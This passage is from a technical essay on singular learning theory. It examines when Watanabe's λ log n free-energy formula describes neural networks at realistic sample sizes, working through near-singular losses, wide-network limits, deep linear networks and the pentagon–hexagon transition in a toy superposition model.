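In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) estimated C(n) for trained networks. At each of about 15 sample sizes, they trained 100 models and measured the cross-validated test loss. They then fitted a curve to the losses and used the curve's slope to estimate C(n). For a small residual network with 298,542 weights, trained on the CIFAR-10 images, C(n) was 5,805 ± 1,145, or 1.9% of the number of weights. For a LeNet network with 43,746 weights, trained on handwritten digits, it was 231 ± 204.

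These estimates come from ordinary training rather than from sampling a posterior. The main fitting method also assumes an S-shaped curve, which partly accounts for the leveling off at large n. Still, the capacity changed with n over the tested range, and a single fixed coefficient cannot describe that change.

### A loss that is almost singular

Suppose one weight w has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and

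K(w) = εw² + w⁴,

where ε is small and positive. The second derivative at the minimum is 2ε, so the model is regular and λ = ½. With ε = 0 it would be singular, with λ = ¼.

The substitution w = u/n^(1/4) turns nK into ε√n u² + u⁴. Apart from negligible effects at the edges of the prior, λ(n) therefore depends only on the product ε√n. When the product is small, the quartic term dominates and λ(n) is about ¼. When it is large, the quadratic term dominates and λ(n) is about ½. The change is centered near n = 1/ε². For ε = 0.001 that is a million examples:

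| n | λ(n) | Exact −log Z(n) | ¼ log n | ½ log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.27 | 2.43 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| 10⁶ | 0.37 | 3.83 | 3.45 | 6.91 |
| 10⁸ | 0.49 | 5.88 | 4.61 | 9.21 |

At 10⁸ examples the slope has almost reached ½, yet ¼ log n is still closer to the actual complexity than ½ log n, because the complexity is the area under λ(s), including the long stretch where λ(s) is near ¼. The correct term, ½ log n, becomes the better approximation only at around n = 4 × 10¹¹. The theorem is correct for this model, but at a million examples, setting ε to zero gives a better approximation.

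### Directions the data cannot yet reveal

A model with many weights can have a different small curvature in each direction. Take a network with H fixed features, one output, trainable output weights with standard normal priors, unit Gaussian noise and a true function of zero. If the feature covariance matrix has eigenvalues ν₁, …, ν_H, then

−log Z(n) = ½ Σ log(1 + nν_j) and λ(n) = ½ Σ nν_j/(1 + nν_j).

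Direction j adds ½ to λ(n) once nν_j is well above 1, and almost nothing while nν_j is well below 1. As n grows, λ(n) approaches H/2, as in any regular model with H weights.

Let the eigenvalues fall as ν_j = e^(−j). A direction then becomes visible at about n = e^j, and the complexity is roughly

**½ Σ (log n − j), summed over j below log n, or about (log n)²/4,**

as long as n is below e^H. For H = 100 and n = 10⁶ this estimate gives 48, and the exact sum is 45. The leading term of the free energy formula gives 50 log n, or 691. Adding the constant, −2,525, makes the formula negative, as in the earlier linear example.

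The effective coefficient is 6.7 at a million examples, and it rises by about ½ whenever n grows by a factor of e. It doesn't get close to 50 until n is around e¹⁰⁰, or 3 × 10⁴³. At that sample size the slope is right, but the leading term alone still overstates the complexity by a factor of about two. The error doesn't fall to 10% until n is around 10²⁴¹.

Watanabe's 2026 calculation for fixed hidden weights contains the same effect. To leading order, he finds that the test error per output is half of

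H/n − (1/n) Σ 1/(nν_h + 1),

averaged over the random hidden weights. He then drops the sum, which is valid for a fixed network as n goes to infinity, and gets H/(2n). The sum is negligible only if n times nearly every eigenvalue is large. In the example with H = 100 and a million examples, it equals 86.7, so dropping it changes the predicted test error from 6.7/n to 50/n. His comparison of fixed and trained hidden weights at finite n therefore depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall, as well as on the number of units.

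### "Learning zero"

Dmitry Vaintrob's 2026 post *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* makes a related argument about networks whose hidden weights are trained. Vaintrob accepts that the free energy governs Bayesian generalization and that λ̂, which researchers estimate by sampling parameters near a trained network, measures something real. But Vaintrob argues that at realistic sample sizes λ̂ usually isn't a property of a singularity, although researchers often interpret it as one.

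The post makes exceptions for highly symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic models, and for models with perhaps 20 parameters. Vaintrob avoids both by using a network with one input, one output, 128 tanh units and no biases, which has 256 weights. The inputs are standard normal and the true function is zero. This setup is meant to favor singular learning theory, since the network has an exact singularity and known limiting behavior.

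The argument uses an expansion of the network's output in Hermite polynomials. These are orthonormal under the normal distribution, so the mean squared output is the sum of the squared coefficients. Since tanh is an odd function, only polynomials of odd degree appear. Vaintrob calls each polynomial a mode, by analogy with the vibrations of a physical system, in which higher modes take more energy to excite.

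How fast the coefficients fall depends on where tanh becomes infinite in the complex plane, and the nearest points are ±iπ/2. For hidden weights of size up to 1, the squared coefficient of degree k therefore falls roughly as exp(−π√k). Vaintrob confirmed this kind of decay for random networks with hidden weights between −1 and 1, using a numerical integration rule accurate enough to resolve the tiny coefficients. Estimating them from random inputs would have taken more samples than the largest training corpora contain.

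A mode affects Z(n) only if n times its squared coefficient is not small. At a given n, the visible modes are roughly those with k below (log n/π)², about half of which are odd. Each can add at most ½ to λ(n), which gives

λ(n) ≲ (log n)²/(4π²).

At a million examples this bound is 4.8. The post took the limiting λ to be 64, half the number of hidden units. To reach 64, the network would need 128 visible modes, the last of degree 255, and so at least e^(π√255), or about 6 × 10²¹, examples. Vaintrob concludes that the singular structure becomes visible only at "data sizes larger than the size of the visible universe".

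The bound is only an upper limit on λ(n). Vaintrob conjectures that λ(n) grows as the square of log n, which would make the free energy grow as the cube of log n. The conjecture rests on the stated assumption that the visible modes are unrelated to one another. In a sampling experiment at a range of temperatures, λ̂ rose roughly in proportion to the square of log n, but Vaintrob warns that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable and that the measurement could be flawed.

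### The correction to λ and the new threshold

Ben Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, and Watanabe, who emailed Vaintrob, corrected λ from 64 to about 5.65. Vaintrob attributed the 64 to a misremembered result but maintained that the free energy stays well below its asymptotic form until n is very large.

The correction greatly reduces the number of visible modes needed. A coefficient of 5.65 requires only 11 or 12, the last of degree 21 or 23, and these become visible at about 2 to 4 million examples. Taken at face value, the argument now implies that an ordinary dataset could be large enough to reach the threshold.

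However, this count puts the threshold far too low because the modes are not independent. Units with similar hidden weights compute nearly the same function, so their output weights cannot adjust every visible mode separately. Calculating λ(n) directly avoids this problem. For any given hidden weights, the network is linear in its output weights, so λ(n) is the sum ½ Σ nν_j/(1 + nν_j) from the fixed-feature model, averaged over the hidden weights and weighted by exp(−nK)φ.

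The calculation is simplest when the inputs and the hidden weights are both uniform between −1 and 1 and the output weights have standard normal priors. For 128 units combined, the first three eigenvalues are about 11.6, 0.0039 and 0.0000018, and each later one is roughly 2,200 times smaller than the one before. A million examples fully constrain the first two directions, partly constrain the third, and barely constrain the rest.

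| At n = 10⁶ | Free energy formula | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 5.65 | about 1.3 |
| Complexity | 78 (leading term) | at most 12.8 |

In this version of the network, λ(n) does not reach 5.65 until n is above 10³⁰, because the eleventh direction has to become visible first and each new direction takes about 2,200 times as much data as the one before it.

Vaintrob's normally distributed inputs sometimes take larger values, where tanh bends more sharply, so more directions can be detected at a given n. λ(n) can still be bounded, because a few shared rational functions approximate the outputs of all 128 units very closely. With hidden weights between −1 and 1, λ(n) is at most 3.6 for a million examples and at most 5.2 for ten billion. The bound grows more slowly than the square of log n, so the quadratic growth in Vaintrob's experiment cannot continue indefinitely.

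Vaintrob's main conclusion about this network therefore still holds after the correction, although the mode count alone no longer supports it. The formula overestimates the complexity at realistic sample sizes, so the zero function is easier to learn than one would expect from λ.

### Networks whose threshold does not grow with width

Gerraty's second point was about how far the example generalizes. Vaintrob had described the threshold as "roughly exponential in model size". In the tanh network of width H, λ is about √H/2, so λ(n) reaches its limit only after about √H directions have become visible. With bounded inputs, quadrupling the width doubles that number and roughly squares the sample size needed. Gerraty noted that this argument depends on λ growing with width, which doesn't happen in every network.

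His main counterexample was a wide linear network, with or without a softmax output, whose λ does not depend on the width, according to Aoyagi's theorems. The earlier linear network with one input, one output and 128 hidden units confirms that the threshold can be very low. Its complexity is close to ½ log(1 + 128n), so λ(n) is already about 0.496 at n = 1, and its limit is ½. A wider network with the same priors gets this close to the limit at an even smaller n. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and added that λ is also low for activation functions whose power series have few terms.

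Gerraty also cited Aoyagi's theorem for ReLU networks and suggested that they would probably behave similarly. The evidence for this is weaker. In the earlier ReLU example with 128 units, λ is zero, but the complexity rises toward 177. Since the complexity is the area under the effective coefficient λ(s), λ(s) must stay above zero long enough to accumulate that total, which grows in proportion to the width. The threshold may therefore depend on width even if λ does not.

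Activation functions differ greatly in this respect, so the tanh result does not extend to all wide networks. But it does rule out the general claim that λ log n describes a singular network once n is a few thousand times the number of weights. The tanh network has 256 weights, so ten billion examples is about 40 million times that number.

### Do small changes to the loss destroy the singularity?

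Vaintrob raises a second objection in another post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Watanabe's limit uses the singularities of the exact population loss. Researchers usually have in mind a simplified loss, in which the network computes a clean algorithm perfectly. The real loss differs slightly, for example because sigmoid units can only approximate a polynomial or because computers store weights with limited precision.

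Almost any such difference can remove a singularity. Vaintrob calls being singular a "measure-zero property" of a loss function, meaning that a randomly chosen loss has zero probability of being singular. On this view, the true limit for a real network should be close to that of a regular model, with small corrections for symmetries of the architecture. The singularities of the simplified loss might then be unrelated to the real free energy.

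The loss εw² + w⁴ illustrates this. Any nonzero ε, however small, changes λ from ¼ to ½. A negative ε does so by splitting the minimum into two regular ones. But the change matters little at moderate n. In the table for ε = 0.001, λ(n) is 0.27 at 10,000 examples, close to the value of ¼ for the singular loss w⁴. The quadratic term becomes important only when n approaches 1/ε². The singular loss can therefore give the better estimate of λ(n) at every sample size used in practice, even though it gives the wrong limit.

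In *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, Watanabe and Amari had already studied true functions close to a singularity. The journal version is *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities* (2003). They observed that in practice the true function is seldom exactly at a singularity. Their analysis also includes the noise in real data, which the one-weight example leaves out.

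Their model multiplies one weight a by a vector of N weights b and uses the products as coefficients of N orthonormal functions. The model is singular if the true function is zero, and the test error is then 1/(2n). If the true function is far from zero, the test error is N/(2n), as in a regular model with N coefficients. In between, the error depends on D, which is n times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the singular model y = 0. For a fixed nonzero true function, D grows in proportion to n, so the test error moves from near 1/(2n) toward N/(2n) as more data is collected.

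For large D, they derive the test error as approximately

[N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/(2D)] / (2n).

With N = 6 and D = 50, the bracket is 5.85, close to the regular value of 6. They conclude that the test error always stays below the regular value for N of 4 or more, so the singularity still helps when the truth is not exactly on it. For N = 2, however, the error rises above the regular value once D passes about 4, and for N = 3 it does so when D is between about 7 and 23. A nearby singularity can therefore make prediction slightly worse than it is in either limit.

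In the one-weight example and in Watanabe and Amari's model, one small quantity separates the real problem from the singular one, so the singular problem's coefficient can hold over a long range of n. A network may instead have many small quantities of different sizes. In the example of fixed features with eigenvalues e^(−j), no single coefficient holds over a long range of n. At a million examples, treating the invisible directions as exactly flat and the visible ones as fully determined gives a coefficient of about 6.5, close to the correct 6.7. But the boundary between visible and invisible directions moves with n, so no single singular model describes the whole curve.

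A wide spread in the sizes of the quadratic coefficients does not always cause problems. Suppose 100 independent weights have losses e^(−j)w_j² + w_j⁴, for j from 1 to 100. As n grows, λ(n) approaches the regular value of 50. Without the quadratic terms, λ would be 25. At a million examples λ(n) is 26.6, because about 93 of the weights still behave as if their losses were purely quartic. The quartic terms limit these weights even though the data cannot yet detect their quadratic terms. The fixed-feature model has no higher-order terms, so directions whose quadratic terms are undetectable add almost nothing to λ(n).

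The objection is weakest for singularities that come from the architecture. The earlier linear network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units has a λ of 5,000 whatever the true matrix is, because many weight settings produce each product matrix. The architecture makes λ 200 times smaller than half the number of weights, so the correction is large. A change that acts on the weights, such as limited numerical precision, can still break the degeneracy, but again it affects the free energy only once n is large enough for the change to be detectable in the data.

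Vaintrob acknowledges that the two objections are not strong by themselves, since approximations with terrible worst-case guarantees often work well in practice. Vaintrob then asks which learning problems, and which ranges of n, a singular model can describe. For the near-singular losses above, the answer depends on how large the small terms are relative to powers of 1/n, and on whether higher-order terms constrain the parameters along directions that cannot yet be resolved from the data.

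## When width and data grow together

Watanabe's formula describes a fixed network as n grows. Fixing the data and letting the width grow gives a different answer, as the earlier linear model with d weights and prior variance 1/d shows. For the population loss, the model's complexity is (d/2) log(1 + n/d). This follows the λ log n law, plus a constant, as n grows with d fixed, but approaches n/2 as d grows with n fixed. When n = d, it is about 0.35d, which neither limit predicts. Large networks usually have n and d both large, so a theory of them has to specify how the two grow together.

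The infinite-width limit also has two versions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a 2026 paper, explains that the limit depends on how fast the initial weights shrink as the width increases. If they shrink like one over the square root of the width, the hidden units keep their initial features during training. If the output weights shrink faster, the features change even in the limit. In Bayesian terms, this is a choice of prior. The slower scaling leads to a Gaussian process and the faster one to mean-field theory.

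### The Gaussian process limit

A wide network's output is a sum over many hidden units. If the weights are independent under the prior, with variances inversely proportional to the width, the outputs at any n inputs become jointly Gaussian as the width grows, by the central limit theorem. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the argument layer by layer and notes that Bayesian inference then has a closed form. The architecture affects this limit only through the kernel, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs.

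Let G be the n × n matrix of kernel values at the training inputs, and let the noise have unit variance. If the true function is itself a draw from the prior, the average complexity is exactly ½ log det(I + G). As Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, point out, this is the mutual information between the function's values and their noisy observations. If the true function is zero, the complexity is lower by half the effective dimension, tr[G(I + G)⁻¹]. For inputs that arrive at random, the eigenvalues of G are roughly n times the kernel's own eigenvalues μ_j, which gives

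**½ Σ log(1 + nμ_j).**

By Jensen's inequality, this sum is an upper bound on the average over inputs. How fast it grows depends on how quickly the μ_j fall, and so on how smooth the kernel is. For M inputs in a bounded region, or on a sphere in the ReLU rows, the growth rates are:

| Kernel | Growth of the complexity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (very smooth) | (log n)^(M+1) / (log log n)^M | Sharp up to a constant |
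| Matérn with smoothness s | n^(M/(2s+M)) | Sharp up to a constant |
| ReLU, Gaussian process | n^((M−1)/(M+2)), times logarithms | Upper bound |
| ReLU, tangent kernel | n^((M−1)/M), times logarithms | Upper bound |

The sharp rates come from Janz and colleagues and are for the worst possible choice of inputs. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) bounded the squared exponential case by (log n)^(M+1). *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) derived general bounds from the decay of the eigenvalues, but its proof assumes uniformly bounded eigenfunctions. Janz and colleagues know of no one who has verified that assumption for either kernel, and their proof does not use it.

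The ReLU rows come from *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021). The tangent kernel describes a very wide network whose weights all move only slightly from their starting values, so the output is linear in those changes. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* (2023) studies the kernel's eigenvalues for more general input regions and distributions.

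With 10 inputs, doubling the data from one million to two million examples raises the ReLU Gaussian process bound by about 68%, ignoring logarithmic factors, but raises λ log n by only 5%. The rate in the table for the squared exponential kernel is a power of log n, yet with 10 inputs it grows roughly like √n around a million examples.

If an infinitely wide network's kernel has infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, its free energy never follows a λ log n law, because more eigenvalues become detectable as n grows. The free energy of a finite network with fixed features does follow one once n is large enough. For example, if a layer has 10,000 fixed features with eigenvalues μ_j = 1/j², the decay rate of the ReLU tangent kernel for inputs on a circle, then λ is 5,000 and the constant term is −log(10,000!), or about −82,109.

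| n | ½ Σ log(1 + nμ_j) | λ log n | λ log n plus constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,517 | 69,078 | −13,031 |
| 10⁸ | 11,314 | 92,103 | 9,994 |
| 10¹⁰ | 33,037 | 115,129 | 33,020 |

At a million examples, the infinite-width value is 1,566, which is 3% above the exact value, while λ log n is 46 times too large. At 10¹⁰ examples, the infinite-width value is almost five times too large, and the expansion with its constant is nearly exact. The crossover is near n = 10⁸, the square of the width, where the smallest eigenvalue becomes detectable. As in the earlier example with exponentially falling eigenvalues, λ log n on its own is still a poor approximation at much larger n.

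### Deep linear networks

The Gaussian process limit removes any learning of features. Deep linear networks keep some of it and are still solvable. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, let the width, the number of inputs and n grow together with their ratios fixed. They integrate out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. Each integration leaves a problem of the same form, with the kernel multiplied by a number u. For L hidden layers and weight scale σ, u solves

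1 − u/σ² = α(1 − r/uᴸ),

where α is n divided by the width and r measures how large the labels are relative to the prior's expectation.

If α is close to zero, u = σ² whatever the labels are, as in a Gaussian process. For a network with one hidden layer, σ = 1, and as many examples as hidden units, u is 2 when the mean square of the labels is four times its expected value under the prior (r = 4). The data have then doubled the scale of the kernel in the posterior, which cannot happen in a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel.

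Li and Sompolinsky's calculation uses a saddle-point method that becomes exact as the sizes go to infinity. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) proves an exact formula for the marginal likelihood at any depth, widths and n. The formula assumes one output, Gaussian priors, noiseless fitting and no more examples than input dimensions. Its large-size limit gives the same factor of 2 in the example.

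The formula is tractable because the network computes f(x) = θ·x for a single vector θ. Under the prior, θ points in a uniformly random direction, and its squared length is a product of independent chi-squared variables, one per layer. The integral over such a product is a known special function, the Meijer G-function.

When depth and n are both large but far smaller than the width, and σ = 1, one combination governs the result:

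**effective depth = depth × n / width.**

Each hidden layer of width H adds about 2/H to the prior variance of the logarithm of θ's squared length, so L layers add about 2L/H. The data measure n components of θ, which determines the same logarithm with a variance of about 2/n. The effective depth is the first variance divided by the second, or about Ln/H. When it is small, the prior fixes the length of θ and the data cannot correct it, but when it is large, the data determine the length.

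Suppose the squared length implied by the labels is four times the prior average. In Hanin and Zlokapa's limit, the free energy then exceeds that of the best possible prior scale by 0.81 nats per example at effective depth 0, 0.27 at 1 and 0.04 at 10. The total excess is proportional to n and shrinks with depth. A network with 10 hidden layers of 10,000 units has an effective depth of 1 at 1,000 examples. Hanin and Zlokapa stress that the limits of width, depth and data do not commute, because sending the width to infinity first always gives an effective depth of 0.

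The theorem's examples are noiseless and determine θ completely once there are as many of them as inputs, so recovering λ log n requires a different setting. If the labels are noisy, n is far larger than the number of inputs M, and the true θ is nonzero, the data constrain only the M components of θ. The prior on θ has a smooth positive density near the true θ, so the complexity is (M/2) log n plus a constant. Depth and width affect only the constant, through the prior density at the true θ.

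*Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks* (2024) extends the exact results to networks with several outputs, including convolutional ones. It describes a similar theory for nonlinear networks by Pacelli and colleagues as heuristically justified. Li and Sompolinsky also call their extension to ReLU networks heuristic, though its predictions matched simulations at modest depth.

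### A cost for every neuron

Mean-field theory covers the case where output weights shrink fast enough for hidden units to learn features. A model with no inputs shows what this does to the free energy. Let the output be the average of H weights with standard normal priors, let the true output be 1 and let the noise have unit variance. Then

**−log Z(n) = ½ log(1 + n/H) + nH / (2(n + H)).**

As n grows with H fixed, this approaches ½ log n − ½ log H + H/2. The learning coefficient is ½ at any width, but the constant includes ½ for every weight. With H = 1,000 and a million examples, the complexity is 503 and λ log n is 6.9. λ log n does not reach 500 until n is e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴.

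The penalty of ½ is the relative entropy between a normal distribution with mean 1 and one with mean 0. The average of many weights is close to 1 mainly when the weights look like draws from the distribution with mean 1, which has probability about exp(−H/2) under the prior. A mean-field network works the same way. The posterior concentrates on a distribution of neurons whose combined output fits the data, and the leading penalty is H times the relative entropy of that distribution from the prior.

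*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) develops such a theory for addition modulo a prime P. The network has one hidden layer with squared activations, and the data are the whole addition table. Given the average prediction error, the incoming weights of different neurons are independent and follow the same distribution. That distribution determines the kernel, which in turn determines the error, so the solution is an error consistent with the distribution it produces.

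Lowering the noise variance acts like adding data. For P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the solution changes abruptly as the variance falls. When the variance is above 0.227, every neuron's weights fluctuate around zero. Between 0.227 and 0.175, some neurons lock on to one of the frequencies that the task requires, and the prediction error falls by about 30%. Below 0.175, the solutions away from zero dominate.

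They tested the approach most directly on a different task, in which a network with 700 hidden units and 150 inputs learned a cubic function. They sampled 200 networks using noisy gradients, and the weight distributions matched the predictions more closely as the system grew. The network learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas they estimate that the Gaussian process limit needs about 500,000. For modular addition, they solved the equations numerically and compared the solution with another researcher's experiments.

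Their results are physicists' derivations, stated as claims, and are expected to be exact only when width, P and noise scale together in a prescribed way. The modular case also adds a sixth-power weight penalty to make the equations solvable. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob uses the theory as a counterexample to the singular picture, reading it as giving a leading free energy with a fixed number of degrees of freedom per neuron. The value comes from a numerical integral and need not be rational, unlike λ, which always is.

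The irrational value is weak evidence by itself, because the effective coefficient λ(n) is usually irrational at finite n even in models where the formula works well. Growth in proportion to the number of neurons is stronger evidence. The addition table has P² inputs and P outputs per input, so a network with at least P² neurons can set all P³ output values using only its output weights. λ is therefore at most P³/2, however many more neurons the network has. Each additional neuron still adds to the free energy, but in Watanabe's formula this contribution is part of the constant term.

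The asymptotic term in the free energy is at most (P³/2) log n, and the neurons contribute a constant times H. A rough comparison shows that, with P fixed, the asymptotic term becomes larger only when n is exponential in H/P³. This agrees with Vaintrob's statement that the mean-field prediction holds, in a certain idealization, until n is exponential in the number of neurons. In the scaling that Rubin and colleagues use, H grows like P⁴, so the threshold for n is exponential in P.

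### Singular values that follow a power law

Vaintrob's other counterexample is a linear network that learns a matrix W as a product of two matrices, each no larger than W. Low-rank adaptation trains a product of this kind and adds it to a frozen weight matrix. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) analyzes that setting with learning coefficients, and its free energy expansion has the usual bounded remainder when the matrix sizes are fixed.

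The learning coefficient λ of a linear network depends on the rank of the true matrix, and therefore on how many of its singular values are exactly zero. *Dead Directions* shows this explicitly for networks with two or three weight matrices. Its algorithm uses singular values as coordinates, which turns the prior volume into a product of powers and differences. It recovers Aoyagi's exact values of λ and its multiplicity m.

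Real weight matrices rarely have singular values that are exactly zero. Vaintrob reports that most of them roughly follow a power law, s_i = i^(−a), with a between about 0.3 and 0.5. To apply the singular formula, one would set every value beyond some cutoff to zero. Vaintrob argues that this fails for every cutoff and gives the wrong growth law for the free energy, but leaves out much of the mathematics.

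A rough calculation supports part of the argument. It assumes a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with a = 0.4, two square factors, independent inputs of unit variance and unit noise. With n examples, the noise hides singular values below about √(1,000/n). About (n/1,000)^1.25 values are therefore detectable, which is 18 at 10,000 examples, 316 at 100,000 and all 1,000 at about 251,000. Because the spectrum has no gap, no single cutoff stays right when n changes by much.

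Keeping 100 singular values gives λ = 398,750, only about 20% below the 500,000 from keeping all of them. The discarded values matter more because their squares add up to 7.3, so a network that learned only the truncated matrix would lose about 3.7 nats per example. The total loss grows linearly in n until the network learns the missing values, and a formula with a fixed λ cannot describe that change.

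Vaintrob's condition for the singular formula is that n must be far larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero singular value. The noise in a matrix of this size raises that threshold by a factor of about 1,000. Once n is well above 251,000, the matrix counts as full rank and the coefficient is 500,000. The threshold grows as a power of the matrix size, far more slowly than an exponential, and it is below the number of weights, 2 million, because each example supplies 1,000 output values. Power-law singular values therefore rule out a fixed truncation over a wide range of n, but the asymptotic slope can still hold at attainable n, even if the constant is large.

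### Theories that take both limits at once

Most recent work on joint limits starts from wide networks and does not use singularities. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, calculate the limiting free energy of randomly initialized networks as width and n grow in proportion. They compare the tangent kernel with the kernel of the last hidden layer. They treat each network as linear in its weights, so its free energy is a quadratic term plus half the log determinant of an n × n matrix. Both terms generally grow in proportion to n. The tangent kernel fits better only when n is much larger than the width, and in their experiments this advantage disappeared after training.

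*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) studies nonlinear networks whose hidden weights are also trained. It predicts a transition at a critical amount of data, above which hidden units specialize. Below that amount, the free energy is approximately what Gaussian hidden weights would give, whatever the prior on those weights. The prediction comes from comparing two free energies per example, and the paper calls the resulting formula heuristic.

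In singular learning theory, Watanabe's comparison of fixed and trained features comes closest to a theory of width and data growing together, but it requires the sample size n to be far larger than the width. Rosso and colleagues write that the role of the learning coefficient in overparameterized architectures is still poorly understood.

A 2026 discussion under the LessWrong post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* concerns the same gap. One commenter objects that singular learning theory takes n to infinity, which is the opposite of overparameterization. A defender of the theory replies that scientists use asymptotic expansions successfully in many fields, and that only experiments can show when one is valid. The commenter answers that one can also work out particular cases, and guesses that wide Bayesian networks usually start to generalize correctly before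 the leading terms of Watanabe's expansion become larger than the "lower-order" ones.

The solvable cases support the commenter on the size of the terms. In the model with 1,000 averaged weights, the constant is more than 70 times λ log n at a million examples. But that constant is the same for every setting of the weights that gives the right output, so it cannot make one of those settings more probable than another. The commenter makes a related refinement in a footnote, asking which terms account for the difference in posterior probability between functions that fit the data equally well.

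## Choosing between solutions at finite sample size

Researchers mostly use the free energy formula to compare two solutions within one network. The posterior probability of a region of parameter space is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the free energy computed over that region alone. The relative probability of two regions depends only on their difference in F, so any constant they share cancels, however large it is.

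As Levine notes, the expansion also holds region by region, with each region's own learning coefficient. For regions A and B this gives

**F(B) − F(A) ≈ n ΔL + Δλ log n + Δc,**

where each Δ is B's value minus A's, L is the lowest loss in the region and c is the constant term. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, also fold the log log n term into c, because it hardly changes over the range of n they study.

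If region B has a lower loss and a higher λ than region A, A has more posterior mass at small n and B has more at larger n. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* describes this as the posterior jumping from one neighborhood to another. With K regions, the free energy of the whole network is at most log K below the lowest free energy of any single region.

### Which terms cancel

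The entropy term nS cancels, and so does the normalizing factor of a Gaussian prior, since both regions have the same number of weights. Any part of the network that does the same job in both regions, independently of the rest, cancels as well. Several contributions generally remain:

- the prior density at each solution, which is lower for solutions with larger weights;
- the curvature of the loss around each solution;
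- the room that unused weights have to move without changing the output;
- the number of equivalent copies of each solution.

The last item can be large in wide networks. Suppose a layer has 1,000 interchangeable units, solution A uses 10 of them in distinct roles, and solution B uses 20. There are about 985¹⁰ times as many ways to assign units to B's roles as to A's, so B's constant is lower than A's by ln(985¹⁰) ≈ 69. B's advantage grows with the logarithm of the width, and λ does not include it.

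Sampling noise also affects the comparison between regions. The remainder in Watanabe's formula is bounded when each region's free energy is measured relative to the training loss of its own best parameter. If the two best parameters make different predictions, the difference between their total training losses has a random part that grows like √n. Chen and colleagues often replace the training loss with the population loss, which removes this random part.

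*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* writes the remainder as a term that vanishes as n grows, which would leave no constant to compare between solutions. Watanabe's theorem only shows that the remainder stays bounded, so using λ alone to track a transition requires a separate argument that the difference in constants, Δc, is small.

### How the constant moves a crossing

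Suppose region A has a loss 0.001 higher than region B's, and λ is 50 for A and 100 for B. If we ignore the constants, B's free energy falls below A's once 0.001n exceeds 50 log n.

| B's constant minus A's | B overtakes A near |
|---|---|
| +300 | n = 990,000 |
| 0 | n = 670,000 |
| −300 | n = 340,000 |
| −600 | never behind |

In the last row, B has the lower free energy at every n, so the predicted transition disappears. This happens when B's constant is lower by more than about 491. In the third row, the formula also gives B the lower free energy below about 400 examples, but there is little reason to trust the formula at that sample size. A difference of 10 between the constants would shift the crossing by less than 2%, so the constants matter here only if their difference is comparable to 50 log n, which is about 670 at the crossing.

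The noise is smaller in this example. If B matches the truth and the errors are Gaussian, the difference in total training loss has a standard deviation of about 37 at the crossing. A change of that size moves the crossing by about 40,000 examples in either direction.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the posterior near a crossing as a mixture of the two regions. Here the change is abrupt, since the odds shift from 10 to 1 in favor of A to 10 to 1 in favor of B over about 5,000 examples, less than 1% of n.

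When the two solutions have the same loss, the constant matters much more. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) makes this comparison for exact solutions and concludes that, in the large-sample limit, the posterior increasingly favors the one with the smaller λ. At smaller n, however, the posterior may favor the other solution. If the solution with the smaller λ has a λ lower by 1 and a constant higher by 20, the posterior favors it only when n exceeds e²⁰, or about 485 million examples.

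### The toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a small network, with 12 weights and 6 biases, that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. Only one input is nonzero at a time, and each has its own direction in the two-dimensional hidden space. In the solutions they study, these directions form regular polygons. With a pentagon, the network reconstructs only five of the inputs, while with a hexagon it reconstructs all six less accurately.

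| | Loss | λ | Contribution of the prior to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The values of λ are exact. Near each solution the loss rises quadratically in some directions and is flat in the others, so λ is half the number of directions in which it rises. The ignored input's two weights and bias can change slightly without raising the loss in the pentagon but not in the hexagon, which accounts for the difference of 1.5 in λ.

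Chen and colleagues used only the prior density for the constants, which under a standard normal prior contributes half the squared length of the parameter vector. With these constants, the formula predicts the change from pentagon to hexagon at n = 601, rather than at about 445 without them.

They then sampled the posterior at sample sizes up to 1,000, using ten datasets at each size, and sorted the posterior samples by number of corners. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. With five inputs, the sampled posterior moved from squares to pentagons as the sample size grew, as predicted. With four inputs, the square fits perfectly and dominated at every sample size.

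This comparison is reliable only over a narrow range of sample sizes. Below about 400 examples, many samples lie far from any known polygon, and Chen and colleagues advise against giving the match there much weight. At 4,000 examples the sampler fails because most chains stay near the polygon where they began. Even at the transition there are more than 30 examples per parameter, so the test provides little evidence about networks with more parameters than data.

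The agreement on the location of the crossing is also weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues say that the constant terms are not well understood and assume that the prior density is the main contribution. Laplace's method gives the other contributions for these two polygons:

- The unused weights and bias of the pentagon can move freely over a region with about 1.4% of their prior probability, which raises the pentagon's constant by 4.3.
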